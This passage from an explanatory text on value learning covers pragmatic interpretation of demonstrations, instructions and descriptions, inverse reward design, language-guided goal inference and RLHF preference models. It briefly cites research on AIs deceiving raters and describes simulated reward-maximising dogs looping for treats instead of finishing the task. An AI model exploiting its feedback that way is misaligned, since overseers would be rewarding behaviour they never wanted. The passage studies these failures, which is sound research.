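4. Q itself equals the reward from this turn plus γ times the average Q on the next turn, after the robot has updated its beliefs.

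The rules are circular because Q depends on how the robot interprets her actions, and the right interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve them backwards in time, starting from the last turn, where Q is easy to calculate because there are no later turns to teach for. They then step back one turn at a time, finding at each step a fixed point where her choices and the robot's interpretation agree. This resembles the solution of Shafto and colleagues, except that the teacher in their model cares only about what the learner believes, while this person wants to get the job done.

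Fisac and colleagues tried it on a simulated cooking task. A person wants either soup or salad, and can't or won't tell the robot which. Both need tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. The robot initially believes she wants salad, but she wants soup. On her second turn she does nothing. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so she probably wants soup, and it makes the soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but assumes she acts as if it already knew which dish she wanted. It learns too little from her inaction to revise its belief, so it doesn't make the soup.

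In a larger version with four recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is very large with a careful partner but nearly disappears at β = 1, because a partner who often acts at random may miss a chance to add spinach for no reason.

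The table compares well-matched pairs of robot and person. In the right-hand column, the simulated person teaches exactly as the robot expects, and in the left-hand column she acts as an expert who ignores what the robot is learning. The table doesn't show what would happen if a pragmatic robot were paired with a person who wasn't teaching.

Two players who follow the four rules can still misunderstand each other, because there may be several fixed points. Suppose a woman can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If the robot takes each button to mean its own color, she should press red to get a red object. If the robot swaps the colors, she should press blue instead, and this works just as well. People usually settle on the obvious convention without discussion, but a robot that calculates its convention may arrive at a different one.

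The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state of the world. This is much easier than a general game of hidden information, but it still belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. The robot has to plan for every combination of kitchen state and belief it might come to hold about the recipe. That was manageable with three ingredients and four recipes, but real kitchens have many more of both.

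### The case for reading people pragmatically

These results support a general argument, which goes beyond any one algorithm:

1. The person an assistant serves wants it to do well, and knows that it learns from what she does.
2. She therefore chooses her actions partly for what they will teach it.
3. An observer who ignores this will miss some of what her actions convey.
4. The assistant's model of how she teaches is accurate enough that using it does more good than harm.
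5. So the assistant should read her pragmatically.

There is decent evidence that people teach, at least when an experimenter asks them to. It is less clear that they do so during everyday tasks, such as loading a dishwasher while a robot watches. That a literal observer misses something follows from Bayes' rule, since an observer with the right likelihood can't do worse on average than one with the wrong likelihood. The remaining assumption is that the assistant's model of the person is accurate. This is easy to take for granted in a simulation, because the researchers write both the simulated person and the assistant's model.

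Milli and Dragan challenge this argument because a robot might not know whether a person is teaching, and different people may behave differently. They therefore ask whether it is worse to read a teacher literally or to read someone who isn't teaching as if she were.

### Grass or pavement

In their example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a woman cross once. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a woman who is just walking takes each route half the time, while a woman who is teaching always takes the grass, to show that she can.

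Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot calculates:

P(grass allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot sets the chance that she would take the pavement if the grass were permitted to 0, so it concludes that the probability of the grass being permitted is also 0. The literal robot is too cautious if she was teaching. But if she was only walking, the pragmatic robot has become certain of something she never meant to convey, and later evidence can't correct it because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

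To see what these errors cost, suppose the robot later has to cross by itself. A short cut over the grass is worth 4 if the grass is allowed and −8 if it isn't. Keeping to the pavement is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, which costs 1. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot will ask, since a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 is worth more than 1. The pragmatic robot won't bother. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average results are:

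| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| She is teaching | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| She is just walking | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Reading a teacher literally yields 1.5, and reading a walker as a teacher yields only 1. Milli and Dragan prove that the literal mistake is never the worse of the two in any game where person and robot share the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff of a person who behaves as H with a robot that behaves as R. The proof needs only four definitions:

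- H₀ is the literal person, who just does the task.
- R₀, the literal robot, is the best possible response to H₀.
- H₁, the pedagogic person, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₁, the pragmatic robot, is the best possible response to H₁.

It then follows that:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first pair does at least as well as the second because no robot suits a teacher better than R₁. The second does at least as well as the third because H₁ is by definition at least as good as H₀ with the literal robot. The third does at least as well as the fourth because no robot suits a walker better than R₀. The second and fourth pairs are the two mistaken readings, so reading a teacher literally does at least as well as reading a walker as a teacher.

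The theorem is a weaker case against pragmatic reading than it may seem, because it compares how well each robot does when its assumption about people is wrong, but not how often that would happen. If a share *p* of people are teaching, the literal robot averages 1.5p + 1.25(1 − p) in this example, and the pragmatic robot averages 2p + (1 − p). The pragmatic robot therefore does better whenever more than a third of people teach.

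Defenders of pragmatic reading can also point out that small errors needn't matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, place the teaching equations, the Rational Speech Act model and Fisac and colleagues' solution in one framework. They prove that as the mismatch between what teacher and learner assume about each other shrinks to zero, its effect on the fully worked-out solution does too. But the Rational Speech Act model and Fisac and colleagues' solution stop after one or two rounds of reasoning, and Wang, Wang and colleagues note that such models are much more sensitive to mismatches. The mismatch is also large when a robot assumes that a woman is teaching it and she isn't thinking about it at all.

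### Trying it on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested a literal and a pragmatic robot on real people's behaviour. They reused the coloured-tile demonstrations of Ho and colleagues, who had recruited 60 people and asked some to do the task and others to show it. Each robot guessed from the demonstrations which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The pragmatic robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with settings that earlier researchers had fitted to these same demonstrations.

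As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When both robots learned from human teachers, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This was surprising because the pragmatic robot had easily outperformed the literal one when Milli and Dragan simulated teachers from the model.

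One reason could be that some people who were asked to teach didn't really do so. The pedagogic model fitted 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did, and the literal model fitted the other 30% better. In the other group, the literal model was the better fit for about 90% of people. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a group with the 70/30 mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed, so the pragmatic robot was still more accurate. Real teachers must therefore depart from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified.

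Milli and Dragan also tried to fix the pragmatic robot by giving it a model in which people mix teaching and doing the task from step to step. The model predicted the demonstrations far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward didn't improve. Their example with the nine mornings shows how a model can get better at predicting what people do without getting better at inferring what they want.

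This experiment used one task with eight possible answers, and the teachers thought they were teaching another person. People might teach a robot more carefully or more clumsily. The conditions also favoured pragmatic reading, because the experimenters had told people to teach, paid them for it and fitted the model to the results. A household robot would have none of these advantages, so a designer shouldn't expect the gains in the cooking simulation to carry over.

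### Consequences for design

A robot that can't tell whether someone is teaching should probably read that person literally. It loses less by doing so than the cooking results suggest, because a literal robot still benefits when people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning to navigate with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after a demonstration designed to teach it than after an expert one. The teaching demonstration visited several rewarding places, while the expert one went straight to the best place and stayed there.

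A robot can sometimes tell whether a person is trying to teach it. If a woman says "Watch how I do this", finishes what she is doing and seems to know the job, a pragmatic reading is much safer than if the robot merely happened to see her. The preschoolers used similar cues and explored more when the teacher had stopped partway or didn't seem to know the toy. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that an observer who is unsure whether a demonstrator is trying to communicate could, in principle, infer this along with everything else.

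Even a robot that is nearly sure she is teaching should allow for the possibility that she isn't. If it gives a 10% chance that she is just walking, then when it sees her on the pavement, the probability that walking on the grass is allowed falls to about 5%, not 0. It will still usually keep off the grass, but it can change its mind if it sees her cut across the lawn the next day. It could also ask her, which is worth doing when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

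Another approach, which Milli and Dragan suggest, is to make robots easier to teach. A simple robot may be better than a sophisticated one if people can predict what it will conclude. A woman who knows that her robot takes everything literally can walk on the grass to teach it. If the robot looks for hidden meanings, she has to worry about what it will infer when she takes the pavement.

A designer can also let people explain things in words. In a teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that explanations suffered more than demonstrations when teacher and learner didn't perceive the same things, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. If a robot's camera can't distinguish red from brown, "Put the red mugs on the top shelf" will confuse it, while carrying them there one by one may not. But the woman would find it hard to demonstrate an exception such as "unless my grandchildren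 are visiting."

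## Inferring values from instructions and descriptions

The woman with the visiting grandchildren can tell her robot about the mugs in two ways. She can give an *instruction*, such as "Put the red mugs on the bottom shelf today", which tells the robot what to do and so gives it part of a policy. Or she can give a *description* of what she cares about, such as "I want the children to be able to reach things", which gives it part of a reward function. The instruction is easier to follow, but it doesn't help the robot decide where to put the biscuits.

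### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, work out when a helpful speaker should use instructions and when they should use descriptions. They imagine a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. The mushrooms come in nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid doesn't change the value. Each patch contains three different kinds, and the tourist picks one mushroom.

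The speaker in the basic Rational Speech Act model wants the listener to believe the truth, but this guide wants the tourist to pick well. The utility of an utterance *u* is:

U(u) = (1 / H) × Present(u) + (1 − 1 / H) × Future(u)

H is the *horizon*, the number of choices the tourist will make using this advice, starting with the patch in front of him. Present(u) is the average value of what he picks there after hearing *u*, and Future(u) is the average value of what he picks in a random patch. The guide chooses among utterances by the softmax rule.

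Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). If the guide names a mushroom, the tourist takes it when he can and picks at random when he can't. If she describes a feature, he nearly always picks what now sounds best. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues use, three pieces of advice have these utilities:

| Advice | This patch | Random patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
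|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best if the tourist is making only one choice, because it is perfect for this patch, but only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The remark about green is useless here, where nothing is green, but it helps in about three patches out of four, so it is best if he is making four choices. If he is making two, the remark about spots is a good compromise.

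Larger patches favour instructions because a guide can always name the best mushroom, but one feature is less likely to single it out when there are more mushrooms.

### What the guides said

Sumers and colleagues tested whether people talk like this. They recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed their comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 utterances. The guide could see one patch and knew that the tourist would then visit zero, one or three others without her. She chose an instruction or a description from menus and never learned what the tourist did with it.

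People mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions to the other tourists, as the model predicts. More than nine in ten people used both instructions and descriptions.

The researchers then gave the utterances to several artificial listeners and calculated how well each would do in a random patch. A literal listener given "Take the solid green one" learns nothing about patches without one. A pragmatic listener infers what mushroom values would have led the guide to say this, and concludes that green is probably good. A listener that knew all the values would average 1.75.

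| Listener | Average value of a pick |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon the guide was given | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Sumers and colleagues chose the speaker's β to fit these same utterances, which makes the pragmatic listeners look slightly better than they are. But the listener that inferred the horizon did better than the literal one at every β they tried.

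Advice also helped a simulated tourist who went on to learn from his own picks. Over 25 picks, he fell short of the best possible total by 12.1 points without advice, 10.2 when he read the advice literally, 9.6 when he inferred the horizon and 9.4 when he knew it. The literal tourist lost points partly because he kept taking the mushroom the guide named whenever he saw one, even after his own experience suggested that another kind was better. In 57% of the instructions, the named mushroom wasn't the best kind overall.

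### Guessing how far ahead the speaker is thinking

Milli and Dragan warned that a robot does badly if it treats someone as a teacher when she isn't one. Listeners face the same danger when they make assumptions about a speaker's horizon. They will draw general lessons from a remark that was only about one patch if they assume a long horizon, and miss general lessons the speaker intended if they assume a short one.

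Inferring the guide's horizon reduces this danger because the form of her advice is evidence of how far ahead she is thinking. Suppose she can choose only from the three sentences above, β is 3, and horizons of 1 and 4 are equally likely. An eavesdropper who knows what the mushrooms are worth and hears "Take the spotted red one" should be 79% sure that she is thinking only of this patch. If he hears "Green is worth +2", he should be 99% sure that she is thinking further ahead. The tourist has a harder problem because he must infer the horizon and the values together, but he can reason in the same way.

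Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, possibly because people didn't follow the theory exactly. A guide with a four-patch tourist may still have been thinking mainly about the patch she could see. Her words would then be better evidence of what she was thinking than the tourist's actual horizon. But the difference was only 0.01, and it reversed when the tourists also learned from experience.

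Language models may not adjust to the speaker so readily. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models underspecified instructions from two speakers. One speaker expected listeners to fill in missing details from context, and GPT did so 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. The other meant only what her words literally covered. Even when feedback suggested that adding details to her instructions would probably be wrong, Claude did so just as often as before, GPT 79% of the time and Gemini 70%.

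### People don't exaggerate much

A listener who infers the speaker's horizon can still go wrong if he is mistaken about the speaker in other ways. The guide in the model cares only about what the tourist picks, so she should exaggerate. In the patch above, "Spots are worth +2" is false, but it makes the tourist more likely to take the spotted mushroom and raises the average value of his pick from 0.77 to 0.99. The real guides almost always chose the true description instead.

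This matters because the pragmatic listeners modeled the guide as choosing her words for their effect. Given the statement that spots are worth +1, they still treated +2 as quite plausible, and so lost correct information from the guide. The listener that inferred the horizon averaged 0.42 more than the literal one on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. If it had interpreted the instructions pragmatically and the descriptions literally, its overall average would have been just under 0.98.

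Sumers and colleagues suggest combining their speaker's aim of influencing the listener's choices with the older aim of telling the truth. An assistant could then learn more from ordinary remarks. If a user says that she slightly prefers aisle seats, it could take "slightly" at face value rather than as a word chosen to influence its booking. Real descriptions are seldom as exact as "+1", though, and the experimenters gave these guides the values to pass on. People describing their own values may be less accurate without meaning to exaggerate.

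### Lava

Engineers often state what they want as a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should interpret even a reward function rather than take it literally. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava. If the robot maximises the reward function as written, it may drive through lava, because the function doesn't correctly penalise doing so.

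*Inverse reward design* treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice tends to write functions that make the robot behave well, by her own standards, in the situations she had in mind:

P(written | true, situations) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in those situations)

The softmax choice rule applies again, with writing a reward function as the action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function.

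Suppose Alice has included a penalty for driving on grass. If she minds the robot driving on grass, its behaviour on her test maps is worth 5 to her with the penalty and 3 without it. If she doesn't mind, the penalty only causes detours, and the behaviour is worth 4 with it and 5 without it. With β = 1, she includes the penalty 88% of the time if she minds and 27% of the time if she doesn't. A robot that started out 50% sure that she minds is now 77% sure.

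Her maps contain no lava, so a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. She is equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

So a pragmatic reader sometimes infers little from what someone leaves out. When Laura had opened only two of her three letters, listeners learned little from her not saying "all". Similarly, Alice's silence about lava doesn't mean she decided it was harmless, because she never considered the question.

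The robot still has to decide how to act under uncertainty. Suppose it gains 4 points by taking a shortcut over lava if lava is harmless, and loses 100 if it isn't. A robot that maximises its average reward will take the shortcut if it thinks the chance of harm is 2%, since 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 100 is about 1.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the path that does best under the worst of them, so it goes around if even one sampled function penalises lava heavily.

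In their simulations, this robot avoided lava better than one that took the written function literally. It also did better in a version with two sensors that had always given matching readings on Alice's maps. On the new map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Alice's function used only one of the sensors, but a function using the other would have worked equally well on her maps, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

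In a harder version, the robot got 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. It still avoided lava about as well when Alice's reward was a simple formula applied to those measurements. Every method did much worse when she had first trained a program to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the program was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

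Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution would also make it avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold. They expect the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking her follow-up questions. They tested no human designers, and their model treats Alice's errors as random, although real designers' errors may be systematic.

The robot must also know which situations the designer had in mind. An engineer's test maps may be on file, but nobody records what a person was picturing when they told their assistant to keep the grocery bill down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the robot must also know which other reward functions the designer could have chosen. We met this problem of alternatives earlier with "some but not all".

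A designer can provide more evidence of what she wants by writing more than one reward function. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), she writes one for each of several environments, and the method treats each as a separate observation of what she wants. Alice might find it easier to write one function for a lawn and another for a car park than to write one that suits both. The paper reports that this approach reduced the burden on designers and led to better performance.

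### Forks and knives

People don't usually state their wishes completely, because they expect the listener to infer the rest from the situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and then says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She hasn't said how many, but a person watching would bring three of each.

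Their system, CLIPS, gets this answer by treating her actions and her words as evidence of the same plan. It assumes that she has a goal, works out a plan for herself and the assistant together, carries out her own part, and sometimes says a small piece of the plan aloud. For each possible goal and plan:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

Inverse planning with the softmax rule gives the likelihood of her actions. A language model gives the likelihood of her words by estimating how likely someone would be to express that part of the plan in those words.

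In the household tests, there were twelve ways to set the table: plates alone, plates with cutlery, or plates with cutlery and bowls, each for one to four people. Three plates on the table make settings for one or two people very unlikely. The speaker's request for forks and knives makes plates alone unlikely. She could want a setting for four, but then she might well have asked for another plate. If she would have done so half the time, a setting for three is twice as likely as a setting for four. She would also be more likely to mention bowls if she wanted them.

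CLIPS doesn't use its own behaviour as evidence about the plan of the person it is helping. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still might infer that the person was following a plan in which it had nothing to do.

CLIPS then chooses the action that minimizes the expected effort of reaching her goal, even if this goes beyond what she said. In a version of the puzzle with keys and gems, a player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. Another player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. Two gems are still likely goals, so CLIPS opens the door that leads to both gems.

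Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks, and had 100 people judge the puzzles:

| | Gems: probability given to the true goal | Gems: share of its help that was right | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: share of its help that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
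| Literal instruction-follower | n/a | 65% | n/a | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | not tested | not tested |

For the gem puzzles, the literal row shows the better of two versions. In some puzzles, several goals fit equally well, so no observer could have given the true goal a probability of 1 throughout. In the gem puzzles, the other artificial methods that acted on their conclusions needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as CLIPS's.

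GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, often misread the picture and sometimes mentioned keys that weren't there, so its score is weak evidence of how well current models would interpret the request. The comparison between CLIPS and its cut-down versions is more informative. Neither words nor actions were enough by themselves. Words were far more useful than actions in the gem puzzles. In the household tasks, words were a better guide to the goal, but the version that used only words helped about as well as the one that used only actions.

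These tests suited CLIPS in some respects. The researchers wrote the problems to include ambiguous requests, listed the possible goals (4 gems, or 6 to 12 household tasks) and specified by hand which actions a person would be likely to mention. They used a simulated partner, not a real one, to measure how much CLIPS helped. CLIPS also can't ask "How many?", which would often be the easiest solution.

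Later work also combines language with other evidence, but aims to learn more general reward functions. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains robots on demonstrations paired with spoken preferences, because language alone is too ambiguous to specify exactly what someone wants. Commands such as "pick up the cup" identify a task but leave out finer distinctions that matter to the user, so *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also learns from people's comparisons and the reasons they give for them.

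A description is more useful if a language model can apply it to particular cases. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents EARS, in which a language model reads a written description of an objective and judges which of two outcomes better meets it. EARS builds a reward function from many such judgements. In nearly all settings, these reward functions were closer to the true one than those a language model wrote directly, though EARS needed many more calls to the model. But the researchers wrote the descriptions from the true reward function, so the tests left out the difficulty people have in saying what they want.

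### Is language necessary?

If words are this useful, perhaps a machine can't learn our values without them. The philosopher Travis LaCroix defends this view. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, claims that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment, though not a sufficient one. An earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), sets out the main argument in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

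1. Aligning a machine's values with ours is a *principal-agent problem*, the kind that arises when one party (the principal) asks another (the agent) to act on her behalf.
2. Principal-agent problems arise mainly because one party knows something the other doesn't.
3. The more complicated the missing information, the richer the channel needed to convey it.
4. Language is a uniquely rich channel, because it lets us combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of meanings.
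5. So robust value alignment needs language.

Two points support the second step. Economists have shown that if a principal knew everything her agent knew, she could write a contract that made him do exactly what she wanted, even if he wanted something else. Also, two parties who want the same thing can still fail to get it. For example, if I pick a number and we both win a prize when you guess it, our interests match perfectly, but you will probably guess wrong.

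The guessing game is convincing, and it closely resembles an assistance game. The contract result is less convincing because it assumes that the principal can enforce the contract. A homeowner who knows that her builder is cutting corners can refuse to pay him, but she might have no such leverage over a very capable machine, however much she knew about it. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation.

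A stronger objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth step. Even if language is the richest channel, a poorer one might be rich enough. The mushroom tourists learned a lot from messages that paired a feature with a number, and Alice's robot learned what she thought of grass from a formula. LaCroix could reply that these are simple tasks and that the claim concerns robust alignment in complex settings. But the argument includes no independent way to tell which values are too complex to convey without language. We could instead count formulas and code as language, since they also build complex meanings from simple parts, but the claim would then rule out very little of what engineers do.

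LaCroix's second argument is that early AI failed because programmers had to write every rule by hand, and that today's systems still have hand-written objectives, which are brittle in the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning is an exception, since it learns the objective from behaviour. LaCroix replies that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, that people don't behave optimally, and that learning by watching them is slow. The first two points also apply to speech, which Armstrong and Mindermann count as a kind of behaviour.

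The point about speed is stronger. A guide can tell a tourist that a mushroom is deadly, but a tourist who learns only by watching may have to wait until he sees someone avoid it or eat it. Sumers and colleagues similarly note that words can warn listeners about dangers they have never encountered. These cases, and the advantage of words over actions in the gem puzzles, support LaCroix's fallback claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

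LaCroix doubts that language models improve the outlook, arguing that they learn the form of language without its meaning. But LaCroix grants that a functional grasp of language might be enough to address some kinds of misalignment. The language model in CLIPS seems to have had such a grasp, at least for requests about keys and cutlery.

The stronger claim is hard to test cleanly. Suppose a woman loses the ability to speak and write after a stroke, and her husband still knows from her gestures and expressions what she would want, even on hard questions such as whether to sell the house. Although they seem to manage without language, he is drawing on forty years of conversation with her. A machine that arrived after the stroke would have much less to go on.

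## What ratings and comparisons say about a person's values

Most people who help to train an AI system never describe their values to it. They compare two of its answers and click on the better one. Developers turn these clicks into behaviour through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers, or pairs of short clips if the system is a robot.
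2. Engineers fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, which gives each answer a score. They adjust it until its scores make people's choices as probable as possible.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the system to produce answers that score highly.

The second step needs a formula for how probable a choice is, given the scores. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

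P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B. Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). This is the softmax choice rule with two options and β = 1, so anyone who trains a system this way is using a model of how people choose. If 75 out of 100 raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the raters split evenly, the best-fitting scores are equal.

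If raters see everything and choose as the formula assumes, enough comparisons determine how good every possible course of events is, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this result before showing how it fails. The poker player might always pick the worse action, and the result avoids that problem only because the formula assumes that people tend to pick the better one.

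### Off switches and rugs

Jeon and colleagues, who apply the softmax rule to switching off a robot, treat many other kinds of feedback as choices too. To interpret such a *reward-rational choice*, a robot needs to know which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for:

| What she does | Options the robot assumes she had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in each clip |
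| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned movement, smoothly bent by that push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or finishing the plan |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scolding | What it did or what she expected it to do |

In every row but the first, the robot has to guess the options.

Suppose a robot is carrying a tray across a rug when a woman switches it off. She may want the tray but not a robot on her rug, in which case carrying on is worth −2 to her, stopping is worth 0 and going round the rug is worth 2. Or she may not want the tray at all, in which case carrying on and going round are each worth −2 and stopping is worth 0. The robot starts out undecided between the two, with β = 1.

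If the woman could only switch the robot off or do nothing, she would switch it off 88% of the time whether or not she wanted the tray, so the robot would learn nothing about whether she wants it. But if she could also nudge the robot off the rug, she would usually do that if she wanted the tray. She would then use the switch only 12% of the time if she wanted the tray, compared with 79% if she didn't. If she does use the switch, the robot should therefore be 87% sure that she doesn't want the tray.

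If she was in the next room and pressed a button on her phone, she couldn't have nudged it. A robot that assumes she could have will leave tomorrow's tray in the kitchen for no good reason.

Jeon and colleagues call a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give a *meta-choice*, and suggest that robots could learn from it. They also let a simulated robot choose which kind to request. Demonstrations were most useful early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

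### Good dog

Reinforcement learning already uses rewards, so praise and scolding look like the easiest feedback to interpret. A programmer could count praise as +1 and scolding as −1 and have the machine maximize the total. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people give feedback that would work for such a learner.

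Participants in one study had to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping in the garden. The world had nine tiles, and the right route took four steps. In one experiment, each participant saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

People rewarded dogs for making progress, which is a problem if a dog only wants rewards. Suppose an owner gives a treat worth 1 for each step along the path, in either direction, and another for entering the house. A dog that goes straight home earns 4 and the day ends, while one that paces up and down the path for ten steps earns 10.

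Of the 39 people in the analysis, 36 gave feedback that would reward a dog for walking in some loop like this. For loops through the garden, the researchers used each participant's own opinion of whether a dog would accept a scolding to get the praise that followed. About two-fifths of participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths rewarded dogs for being on the path, whichever way they walked.

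A follow-up tested whether people would stop rewarding intermediate steps once a dog had learned the route. They gave smaller rewards over time, but still gave some after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days.

The researchers then had 180 people train dogs that really learned from them. Some dogs maximised reward, while others treated each reward or punishment as a clue to what the teacher wanted and updated by Bayes' rule. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as a clue reliably went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs kept collecting treats outside, and their teachers didn't cut the treats to stop them. These dogs could learn the task, and did so in simulations where a teacher rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes.

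The experiments used simple virtual animals, and a real dog owner might notice sooner that her dog was exploiting her. Still, the result held when the learners looked like children. Sarin, Ho and colleagues likewise report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that does, as long as it communicates disapproval.

If feedback is a message, its meaning depends partly on what the person expected. Suppose a user rates answers by the rule in the last row of the table, with β = 1. She expects an answer worth 6 from a good assistant and gets one worth 5, so she gives it a thumbs-up 27% of the time. She expects an answer worth 2 from a poor assistant and gets one worth 4, so she gives it a thumbs-up 88% of the time. An algorithm that takes her ratings as rewards will rank the worse answer higher.

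### The car and the wall

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that when people compare two clips that each show a series of actions, they judge how good the decisions were. The usual approach instead takes r in the formula to be the total reward collected during each clip.

Suppose people compare two clips of a fast-moving car. In clip A, the car starts out safe, and the clip ends just before it hits a wall. In clip B, the car starts out heading for a wall but escapes with a scrape. If a scrape scores −1 and a crash −50, clip A totals 0 because no damage has happened yet, and clip B totals −1. The standard formula therefore predicts that people will prefer clip A 73% of the time, although most of us would surely prefer B.

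Knox and colleagues replace the total with *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions:

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

The driver in clip A began with nothing to lose and now faces a loss of 50, so the regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. In clip B, a scrape was already the best available result, so the regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. This formula predicts that people will almost always prefer clip B. (When an action's result depends on luck, the full version judges the action by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.)

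The standard formula has another weakness when a task can end early. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is never to arrive. The addition does change regret, because different decisions are now best. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function whose best policies are the right ones, but that this isn't guaranteed if people judge by total reward.

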